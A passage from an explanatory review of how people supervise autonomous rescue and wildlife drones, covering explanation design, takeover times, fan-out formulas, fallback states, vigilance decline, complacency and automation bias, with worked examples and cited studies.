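Shorter notes reduce the reading, but the supervisor still has to decide where to start. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose ranking explanations by how uncertain the drone is and how serious the consequences of its action could be. One way to combine these is to multiply the chance that a decision is wrong by the harm the mistake would do. Suppose one drone flies lower because it is 60% sure it has detected mist, and flying lower unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm. Another is 95% sure it has found a person, and tracking a log while someone drowns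 elsewhere does 100 units. The first decision scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second 0.05 × 100 = 5. The supervisor should check the possible person first, even though that drone is more confident. One of the seven experts made a similar point, saying that the weather alerts didn't seem very important and could be confusing.

### Confident mistakes

The second design change takes the opposite approach by showing detail only for doubtful decisions. It would explain the mist but mark the person only with a coloured border.

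There is a good argument for explaining only the low-confidence decisions. Suppose the drones make 1,000 decisions, 900 of them with high confidence, and that 2% of the high-confidence decisions and 30% of the low-confidence ones are wrong. That makes 18 high-confidence mistakes and 30 low-confidence ones, so explaining just the 100 low-confidence decisions covers 30 of the 48 mistakes. A designer who knew only the confidence of each decision could not cover as many by choosing a different 100.

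The argument depends on the confidence scores staying accurate. If fog makes 10% of the confident decisions wrong, there are 90 confident mistakes, and the explanations cover only a quarter of all mistakes. The supervisor may also have learned that a decision without a box is usually fine. She therefore gets the least help with the errors that the drone's confidence scores fail to flag.

The false sighting in the first video seems to have been such a case. According to Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's list of scenarios, the drone apparently assigned high confidence to its detection of a person, so the interface omitted the detailed explanation. Five of the seven experts believed the sighting was real. Images in the box might have helped them, though perhaps not much, since ten workers who watched this video complained that objects in the stream were hard to recognise.

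Explaining a random sample of the confident decisions would partly fix this. A 5% sample adds 45 explanations and should include about one mistake in normal conditions and four or five in the fog. It would miss most errors, but it might show the supervisor that the confidence scores have become less reliable. High-stakes actions can also require an explanation at any confidence level, so that a drone always shows its evidence before dropping a flotation device. None of this helps with a swimmer the drone never detected, because there is no decision to explain.

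### Explanations that make errors more convincing

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang go further and conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other evidence. Their workers understood far less of the mission when the drone was wrong than when it was right, and they cite earlier research in which explanations raised people's trust in correct and incorrect systems alike. Their experiment can't establish this, because nobody watched the videos without an explanation. The videos also differed in other ways. For example, mist is easier to confirm than a distant person. People in the experiment did, however, often accept a wrong report that came with a reason.

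Other studies disagree about how often people follow wrong AI recommendations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data. Some found that people followed wrong recommendations, and others found little or no sign of it. Describing a model's training data and known biases reduced the problem in some studies and had no effect in others. Ziadeh and Knoche think the results conflict partly because researchers described their tasks too poorly for the studies to be compared. Overloaded users sometimes follow the AI to save effort and sometimes stop using it, and nobody yet knows what determines which they do.

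Telling people how accurate a machine is can also make their decisions worse. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024), about 600 people without medical training looked for cancers in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained one. Red boxes marked suspicious areas. The boxes correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and half of the participants were told this figure in advance. They missed as many cancers as the other participants, but raised more false alarms overall and were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. False alarms increased in the 33% and 67% groups but not in the 83% group.

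Kunar and colleagues suggest that openness led to too much trust, but the choice of figure may also have contributed. They told one group that the red box would highlight the cancer 83% of the time, which is a hit rate. That group saw 58 images with a red box, and the box marked a cancer in only 10 of them, or 17%. In the group told 33%, the box marked a cancer in 4 of 55 images. A participant who took the stated figure as the chance that a box was right would have been badly misled. The experiment can't show what would have happened if participants had been told that chance, which is the more useful number. How the designer describes a detector's weaknesses can also affect how people search. *The message matters* cites earlier work in which people searched more thoroughly after hearing that the detector was more fallible.

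The usual reply to such findings is that explanations should help people check the machine's answer, not just persuade them to believe it. "Person detected, 91%" gives the commander a reason to believe the answer, but she could test it if she also saw a close-up of the object, the whole frame around it, a thermal image from the same moment and the system's second-ranked label, "log". Agrawal and Cleland-Huang hypothesise that helping users to evaluate a decision leads to better outcomes than showing confidence scores, and they want a doubtful explanation to encourage the user to look at the video. They did not test this. Some of their workers looked at the still pictures in the box instead of the live stream, which could be a problem if the drone selects the pictures, because it may select the ones that led it to mistake the log for a person.

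Changing the order in which people see the evidence has more direct support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared people who saw the machine's marks together with the mammogram and people who searched the image before seeing the marks. Those who searched first had fewer misses overall, without an increase in false alarms. In another version, people could choose whether to see the marks, and few did. Supervisors may likewise miss explanations that an interface shows only on request.

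An approver with one image to judge can practically search it before seeing the AI's markings. A supervisor can't search every frame before the drone does, but the display could show the plain picture for two or three seconds before adding the box and label. When the target is a swimmer in fast water, whether that delay is justified depends on how long the commander has to decide.

### Asking for help

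So far the supervisor has had to judge when to intervene, but the system can sometimes detect that it needs her and alert her. In the last of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's videos, a drone failed to carry out its command to return home and issued a request for a person to take control to prevent a crash. The controller icon blinked, and six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. These same experts had mostly accepted the false sighting. They probably did better here because the request described one clear problem and what the person should do about it.

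A drone normally carries on working if the supervisor says nothing, but it can't do that when it has sent her a request. The request therefore needs to include how long she has to answer and what the drone will do if nobody does. For example, the drone can reasonably hover if its route is blocked, but not if its battery is nearly empty.

A system can alert the supervisor only to problems it can detect. It can easily detect a failed command or a lost link, but if a drone misidentifies a log as a swimmer, the error triggers no alert. In other cases, the software has the information it needs to raise an alert but doesn't use it. When eight zebras score just below the wildlife drone's confidence threshold, the software should prompt the operator to look, but it reports that there is nothing to see.

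Designers can't solve this by having the drone request help whenever it is uncertain about a detection, because a commander who gets forty requests an hour about harmless mist will learn to dismiss them like any other false alarm.

### After the supervisor has acted

Supervisors also need to find out whether their interventions helped. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed a chat assistant's logs, and not knowing this was one of the tutors' main complaints. After two months, the researchers added five tools that let tutors filter conversations by features such as length, save them for later, share them with each other, read comments on their own feedback, and message students. The researchers also rewrote the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' feedback.

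The tutors liked the filter and the sharing most. All but one reported feeling more competent afterwards, and the other reported no change. But they wanted the assistant to change its behaviour more often in response to their feedback. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study measured how they experienced the work, not how many errors they found.

Unlike a commander supervising a drone search, who watches a live scene and may have only seconds to act, the tutors read text after the event and could skip most of the 2,493 conversations. Faas and colleagues expect a similar problem in both settings because dull monitoring and repetitive reviewing both give people little stimulation, but they did not study live supervision.

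Two of the changes would need care on a river. A filter that lets supervisors pick the interesting cases will make the work more engaging, but the errors they find will no longer be a reliable measure of how often the machine is wrong, so someone should also review a random sample. Feedback on past decisions seems easier to transfer. If the commander cancels a sighting and the boat later checks the spot, the display can tell her whether it found a log or a person. Knowing matters more if it was a person. If nobody ever visits the spot, there will be no result to report.

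Some of the tutors' difficulty arose because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, not because of the interface. One tutor called a behaviour a problem in one conversation and called the opposite a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree but can't supply the standard. The slider on the wildlife drone similarly leaves users to choose the standard themselves. Two ecologists who set it to 0.2 and 0.5 for the same zebras may agree on everything the camera shows but disagree about how much disturbance the footage is worth.

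## Time to step in, and how many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor who understands an alert perfectly can still respond too late. Suppose the drone over the river has mistaken a log for a swimmer and announces that it will drop its only flotation device. Its picture takes time to reach the commander's tablet, and her command takes time to travel back. In between, she has to notice the announcement, understand what the picture shows, decide to cancel and press the button. The drone then needs a moment to lock its release hook. Her intervention works only if

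communication + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system's response < *T*

where *T* is the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. Here *T* is the veto window, which ends when the device leaves the drone. If a drone makes a mistake without announcing anything, the clock starts with the mistake, and noticing may use up most of the time.

The table gives invented times for a quick response and a slow one.

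| Step | Quick response (seconds) | Slow response (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, both ways | 0.5 | 2 |
| Noticing | 1 | 12 |
| Understanding | 2 | 8 |
| Deciding | 1 | 5 |
| Acting | 0.5 | 2 |
| Drone's response | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 30 |

A 40-second veto window passes the test because even the slow response arrives with 10 seconds left. A 10-second window fails because, although the quick response arrives in time, the slow one arrives 20 seconds after the device has gone ahead.

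If nine responses in ten are quick and one is slow, the average is 8.4 seconds, which is within the 10-second window, but one wrong drop in ten would still go ahead. Designers should therefore plan for the slow response, though a longer window would make a real swimmer wait 30 seconds longer for the float. A faster radio link would shorten the slow response by at most two seconds, whereas a chime that cut the noticing time from 12 seconds to 3 would shorten it by nine.

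An approver goes through the same steps, but a late approval only delays the drop.

### What takeover studies measure

Most of the evidence on how long people take to step in comes from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, mainly about cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over within a limited time. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input as conscious when the driver turns the wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10%. Takeover time therefore includes noticing, understanding, deciding and starting to act, but not the rest of the manoeuvre.

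Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. According to Liang and colleagues, the mean takeover times in that analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, explains that each time is the mean for one experimental condition, so the range does not show the fastest and slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers may have taken much longer, and that "collisions are outliers" in the distribution.

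The pooled studies also showed that the mean and spread of takeover times rise together, so conditions that slow the average driver tend to widen the gap between the average and the slowest drivers. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. They were also quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This is a reason to be careful with the averages, because a supervisor whose system has run for months without trouble lacks that recent practice.

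Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency requests for drivers to take back control. Claims Journal (2017) reports that their 26 drivers, in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, so the upper figure doesn't show how long they would have needed in an emergency. Stanton nevertheless said in *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) that designers have to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median.

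Liang and colleagues express the time budget, which is how long a car should give its driver to take over, as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. The studies they tabulate recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover times from most of these recommendations and found that the buffer averaged 6 seconds, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer allows for the steering and braking that follow the driver's first input, and for drivers who are slower than predicted.

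Takeover time also changes with the budget. In one experiment in the review, budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds produced mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. A quick response may be a poor one, since drivers with tight budgets tend to overreact. But a driver who gets a request very early may take it for a false alarm.

Drivers who must watch the road the whole time are closer to the supervisor of a drone, because often nothing tells them when to step in. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 such drivers on real roads. They analysed 6,206 that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the first input came before the system disengaged.

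The danger often continued after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They compared the lowest time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, in the five seconds before and after, and found that it was lower afterwards in 78.5% of cases. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the handover. The handover didn't necessarily cause the decline, because people often take over when a gap is already shrinking, but a designer who counts only the time until the driver first touches the brake will underestimate the time required.

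None of these figures transfers directly to a commander with a tablet, who may be further from the scene and have more than one machine to watch. But Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, puts the lag between nerves and muscles at about half a second in every human, so nobody can use a veto window of a fifth of a second.

### Five ways to intervene

The time a supervisor needs also depends on what she wants to do. Cancelling is usually quickest, because she only has to know that the action is wrong. To correct the drone, for example by moving the swimmer's marker to the other side of a rock, she has to know what would be right. Taking manual control requires even more knowledge, because she has to know the drone's speed, height and surroundings before she starts flying it. She can hardly supervise the other drones while she is flying one herself.

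She can also change a permission, such as permission to track without confirmation, or lower the drone's autonomy more broadly by changing its role or several permissions together. These changes affect what the drone may do next, but they may not stop what it is already doing. In the requirements model of Agrawal and colleagues, the software checks permissions when it makes a decision, but the model does not specify whether withdrawing permission to track would make a drone stop tracking once it has started. A designer should settle this before a commander relies on withdrawing permission to stop a drone.

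The model describes a drone's work as a set of roles, such as searching, tracking and delivering. Within each role, the drone makes decisions using a shared store of information and the permissions people have given it. People can intervene by adding information, issuing a command or changing a permission. Adding information leaves the planning to the drones. In an example that Agrawal and colleagues developed with firefighters, several drones are mapping a burning building when the firefighters see smoke at one end and record its location in the shared store. The drones change their plan, and one starts searching the windows at that end with a thermal camera.

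Agrawal and colleagues wrote 17 questions for designers to discuss with a system's future users when working out such arrangements for a new mission. The questions cover what information people and drones share, when a person should intervene, when a drone should explain its actions, and how its autonomy should rise or fall. For the drone whose low battery means it needs replacing, the answers establish that the drones must have each other's locations to choose a replacement. If the responders pick a different one, that drone must start tracking, and the drone with the low battery must stop looking for a replacement.

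How a drone should respond to a command deserves particular care. Agrawal and colleagues allow for a drone that obeys regardless of what it knows about its surroundings, and for one that treats the command as information to take into account. The latter is safer if the commander sends the drone towards a power line that only its camera has detected, but she needs the drone to obey if the camera has mistaken a shadow for a power line.

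Another question is what extra support people will need when a system's autonomy changes. If bad weather leads the commander to withdraw tracking permission from six drones, each drone is safer, but she now has six streams of requests to confirm. If she has to fly them by hand, she may need all-round camera views as well.

None of the 17 questions covers how long the person has to respond or what the drone will do if she doesn't. A designer of a human-on-the-loop system should add both questions.

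### When nobody answers

A system's fallback state is what it does when the supervisor is silent, unreachable or has stopped it. The choice of fallback matters most when a drone's radio link fails. Nobody can correct the drone until the link returns, so a human-on-the-loop design becomes a human-out-of-the-loop one, and someone needs to have chosen the fallback beforehand.

| Fallback | When it works well | When it is dangerous |
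|---|---|---|
| Stop: hover or land | Over an empty field | Over fast water, a road or a crowd, or with too little battery to hover |
| Continue | On a search route that the commander has approved | When the next step is a drop that she would have cancelled |
| Return home | With enough battery and a clear route | When smoke or a helicopter is in the way, or no other drone can see the victim |

According to Agrawal and colleagues, most drones have a built-in rule to land where they are or return to their launch point when the battery runs low or something breaks. Neither is always safe. A drone that comes down over a river may hit the swimmer it was filming, and one that flies home may leave rescuers without the swimmer's location, which is why the team's man-overboard drone doesn't fly home.

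An emergency return also needs a safe route. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulator whose emergency button deletes the rest of an aircraft's flight plan and draws a straight line to base. A real drone following that line could fly into hazards the deleted route avoided.

Stopping is also dangerous for a car in a motorway lane with traffic behind it, but slowing down can give the driver more time. A car 100 metres from an obstacle reaches it in 3.3 seconds at 30 metres per second, but in 6.7 seconds at half that speed. Liang and colleagues describe cars that begin to slow when they ask the driver to take over. If the driver never responds, the car still needs somewhere safe to stop.

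A single fallback may not be enough, because conditions change while the link is down. Suppose a drone has ten minutes of battery left and needs four to fly home. It could hover for four minutes in case the link returns, then fly home with two minutes in reserve. If the route home closes, it could land at a place the commander marked before the flight. The stop button should also make clear whether it makes the drone stop tracking, hover, land or cut its motors, so that a supervisor in a hurry doesn't have to remember.

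### How many drones can one person supervise?

The time budget so far has covered one drone with the commander's full attention. The number of systems one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance is called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two times. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person then needs to restore it. (Olsen and Goodrich call this quantity interaction effort, while Cummings and Mitchell treat it as a time.)

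A robot goes through a cycle lasting NT + IT and needs the person for IT of it. It therefore takes up a share IT/(NT + IT) of the person's attention. Dividing the whole of that attention, 1, by this share gives the fan-out:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can search alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, FO = 270/30 + 1 = 10. But with ten drones, the commander would be busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit her to seven drones.

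The "+ 1" depends on whether the robot works while the person interacts with it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide activity time (AT) by interaction time (IT), where AT = O × IT + NT and O is the share of the interaction during which the robot is also active. The result is again NT/IT + 1 if the robot works throughout the interaction (O = 1), but only NT/IT if it stands idle (O = 0), which gives nine drones instead of ten.

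Neglect time proved hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before reaching the goal or getting stuck. These times were much longer than the periods for which users actually left the robots alone. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave it shorter tasks when they didn't trust it. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time without making it more useful.

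Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Wood divide it into checking the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the fleet grows, so ten drones probably need more than 30 seconds each.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting for help:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

WT is the time a vehicle waits in a queue while the person helps another, plus the time it waits because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. IT already includes the time the person spends working out a solution. If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds per cycle, the fan-out falls from 10 to 270/(30 + 60) + 1 = 4.

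The equation includes waiting in interaction time because a drone performs below standard until the commander gets to it, even if she hasn't noticed it and it takes up none of her attention. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast. The wait also depends on the size of the fleet, so a designer can't use a wait measured with four drones to justify a fleet of ten.

### Twelve operators and four aircraft

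Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, mostly with military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four displays. One listed the schedule as text, another showed it as a timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods ahead with suggestions for avoiding them. With these three displays, the operator had to command each aircraft to arm and fire. With the fourth, the aircraft armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

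| Reason for waiting | Mean wait (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator was working on this aircraft's problem | 81.5 | 57.6 |
| Operator was busy with another aircraft | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Operator had not noticed the problem | 263.7 | 239.7 |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell added the waits caused by queues and unnoticed problems to the formula for the busier session, the predicted fan-out dropped by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display, with the smallest drop in the veto version. Automating the routine actions gave operators less to do, but they still had to notice when an aircraft was flying into danger or needed a new plan.

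The display with warnings and suggestions did surprisingly badly in the busier session. Operators became so absorbed in smoothing out future bottlenecks that they lost track of what the aircraft were doing at the time, and long queues built up.

With only three people per display, the differences between displays are weak evidence. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the waits in seconds don't carry over to a real mission. The experimenters recorded a problem as unnoticed when the operator was doing nothing about it or anything else, and that time could include some silent thinking. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is more useful than the exact figures.

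Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one operator controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft, or from 1 to 8 ground vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. There is no standard number of drones per person, so a manufacturer who quotes one should also say what the drones were doing and how often they needed help.

### When the alerts arrive together

Fan-out is calculated from averages, so it works best when requests for help are spread out. Suppose the commander has four drones, each of which needs her for 30 seconds in every 300. If they need her independently, there is about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) that while she is helping one, at least one of the other three needs her too.

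Real requests are often not independent. If fog reaches all four drones at once, she finishes with them after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds. If each drone will do something irreversible after 60 seconds, she can help only two in time. For simultaneous alerts with the same deadline, the limit is *T*/IT, here 60/30 = 2, regardless of how long the drones can operate alone in clear weather. One such minute in a four-hour shift barely changes the averages, so the fan-out formula would still give a limit of four drones.

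An unexpected burst of alerts only delays a system that waits for approval, but in a human-on-the-loop system, any drone the supervisor can't reach in time operates unsupervised.

Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, adapted fan-out into a model that predicts supervision failures in real time, as overload develops. A system using these predictions could make some drones hover before the queue became too long, if hovering was safe.

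The order in which the commander handles the alerts also matters. Suppose one drone has 20 seconds left and needs 15 seconds of her time, while another has 60 seconds left and needs 30. If she starts with the first, she finishes both in time, after 15 and 45 seconds. If she starts with the second, she gets to the first 10 seconds after its deadline. Ranking alerts only by how much harm a mistake would do could lead her to start with the second, so the display should also show the time left for each one. If a drone has 5 seconds left and needs 15 seconds of her time, she can't handle it in time, so the display should leave it to its fallback state and direct her to one she can.

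## Why supervisors lose attention and defer to the machine

Calculations of response time assume that the commander is watching for alerts and is willing to act on them. After three quiet hours, she may have stopped watching properly. Or she may see that the "swimmer" in the picture looks like a log, but let the drone carry on because it has been right all day. In both cases, the drone drops its flotation device on a log. A louder chime may help if she has stopped watching, but not if she looks and still believes the drone.

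### Watching for something rare

In the Second World War, airborne radar operators searching for submarines seemed to miss more echoes as a watch went on. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reported a two-hour test that reproduced the most monotonous part of their job. A pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, one per second. Participants had to press a key whenever it made a jump of double length, which happened 12 times each half hour, or about once in every 150 jumps.

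In Mackworth's two-hour test, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, after which the figure rose to 28%. Most of the decline came within the first hour, so cutting the session to one hour would have prevented little of it. Researchers call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement, and have since observed it in cyber-security monitoring, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

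Researchers still disagree about why supervisors lose attention. Some think too little happens to hold it, while others think sustained watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental capacity. The dispute matters in practice because a bored supervisor needs more to do and a tired one needs rest.

People who are not tired also miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

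Signal detection theory explains why. Suppose the commander checks pictures for swimmers with a sensitivity, d′, of 2.5. If she counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and wants as few mistakes as possible, she should set her response criterion at

*c* = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

where π is the base rate and *c* now measures how reluctant she is to report a swimmer. If half the pictures contain one, *c* is 0 and she misses 11% of the swimmers. If 1% do, *c* rises to 1.8 and she misses 72%, although she is just as good at telling swimmers from logs. In 10,000 pictures she makes about 80 mistakes in all, compared with more than 1,000 if she had kept *c* at 0.

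A rescue service would not weigh misses and false alarms equally, but people still seem to drift toward more misses when targets are rare. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) traced the extra misses to a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target, not a loss of sensitivity. Several of their attempts to improve that criterion failed, so asking a supervisor to be more careful is unlikely to achieve much.

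A supervisor looks for the machine's errors, which become rarer as the machine improves. If a drone's reports go from 90% to 99% correct, she has a tenth as many errors to find, but she will probably miss a larger share of them.

### When the machine always performs the same

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) studied people who had to monitor automation while doing other work, unlike the clock test, which had no automation. The 24 participants steered a moving target with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while software watched four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer drifting and press a key.

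For half of the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. In the last two of the 12 blocks, the researchers switched the software off without changing the display.

The two halves had been about equally good at spotting faults under manual control. After the fourth block with the software running, the half with variable software was catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed. The half with constant software caught significantly fewer from the second block onwards. It improved once the software had failed completely, but still did not catch up.

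Researchers call this automation-induced complacency. Oddly, it made no difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9. Participants with the worse version had seven faults to catch in each block instead of two, so they had far more evidence that the software needed watching. They seem to have become complacent because its performance never changed. Even the better version was much less reliable than most commercial products, and Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still hurt performance when software that is at least 99% reliable fails completely.

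The word "complacency" suggests a fault of character, which seems unfair. The researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel because software would handle the gauges, though they also said the software was imperfect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. A commander who is also talking to the boat crew is multitasking, and a drone that performs consistently gives her good reason to listen to the radio instead.

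The evidence is mixed on whether drivers look away more when a car steers itself. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road under partial automation and others did not.

### Losing the thread, and then the skill

A supervisor who notices a failure may still be slow to respond to it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Depending on the condition, the system offered no help, recommended a choice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed it, or acted alone. The system then failed, and people had to decide by themselves.

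People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and the amount of awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who work out a decision themselves keep track of the reasons for it, but they may not if they only watch someone else decide. On the river, a commander who planned the search knows that she left the east bank until last because of the low sun. If the software planned the search and then crashes, she may have read the same plan and still have to work out why half a bank hasn't been searched.

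This out-of-the-loop performance problem can develop within an hour. Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem, the loss of skill, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they could not automate. These include taking over when something goes wrong, which requires more skill than the routine work did, and the operator no longer does the routine work that would maintain that skill. If software takes over from a pilot who lands drones by hand 200 times a year, and it fails once in every 100 landings, the pilot gets only two landings a year, probably in bad weather.

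Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant can rely on skills they learned by running it manually, but their successors will not have those skills. A system can therefore look safe for ten years and become less safe as its first supervisors retire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* extends the argument to software agents, warning that people who learn a task with an AI's help may never develop the knowledge to oversee the AI. Much of its evidence comes from writing and programming, so it is uncertain how quickly supervisors of sensing systems lose their skills.

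### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people are less ready to take over when they do less of the work, failures should become harder to handle as automation increases. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* by pooling 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when software handles later stages of the work or does more within a stage. They used the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, from acquiring information to carrying out a decision.

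With a higher degree of automation, people generally performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. Researchers nicknamed this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These problems were most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

A drone that only marks possible swimmers on a map is on the safer side of that boundary, but one that proposes to track one of them has crossed it, whether it waits for approval or proceeds unless vetoed. The meta-analysis therefore gives reason for caution about both designs but little help in choosing between them.

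The relationship is also less consistent in some individual experiments. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from a failure when automation had been carrying out the actions. But their situation awareness was higher, not lower, when it had been choosing among the options.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study industrial control rooms, object more broadly that complex systems have emergent behaviour and differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. In their view, researchers therefore can't deduce from experimental averages how people will perform in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning would rather develop principles from observations in realistic settings.

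They then tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) and reported that the expected pattern did not appear when professional operators ran a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. They objected to the choice of automation and to how awareness was assessed, and pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance and perhaps had too little statistical power. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. Wickens had already defended the model against another critic, David Kaber, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying some parts of it and elaborating others could make it more useful to designers.

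The reply seems right that one null result, possibly from too small a sample, can't establish that the trade-off is absent from control rooms. But it doesn't remove Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt about prediction. A professional crew has procedures, alarms and colleagues, any of which might reduce the effects of a failure, and nobody can tell by how much from a pooled average. A rescue service that wants to know whether its commanders can take over from the drones would learn more by making the software fail during an exercise.

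### Looking and still deferring

Attention does not help if the supervisor trusts the machine more than what she sees. This is called automation bias, and it produces two kinds of error. A commander makes an error of commission if she lets the drone track a log because the screen labels it a person, and an error of omission if she ignores a swimmer on the video because no alert has sounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have found both kinds with older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, and that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

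The errors alone don't show which mechanism caused them, because a commander who never looked at the video makes the same omission. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, therefore distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They consider the weak form close to complacency. Supervisors with the weak form need a reason to look at the evidence, which those with the strong form have already seen.

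Researchers can isolate deference by asking for a person's judgement before and after the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a measure of how often someone who was right at first switches to the machine's wrong answer. If the commander correctly identifies 100 logs, the drone then labels them all "person", and she changes her answer to "person" for seven, the rate is 7%. This excludes cases where she would have been wrong without help.

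Researchers first associated automation bias with multitasking, but *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that it also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the machine's answer is hard to check. The evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is inconsistent.

People also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The same person can show both this and automation bias. A commander who accepts 60% of true sightings and 40% of false ones makes both errors often because she has trouble telling true sightings from false ones. Changing how much she trusts the system would reduce one error but increase the other.

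### The West Point comparison

Most research on automation bias has used civilians, even though armed forces are among the most eager buyers of systems that need supervising. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. They took the public sample from a larger 2022 survey, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took part in 2025.

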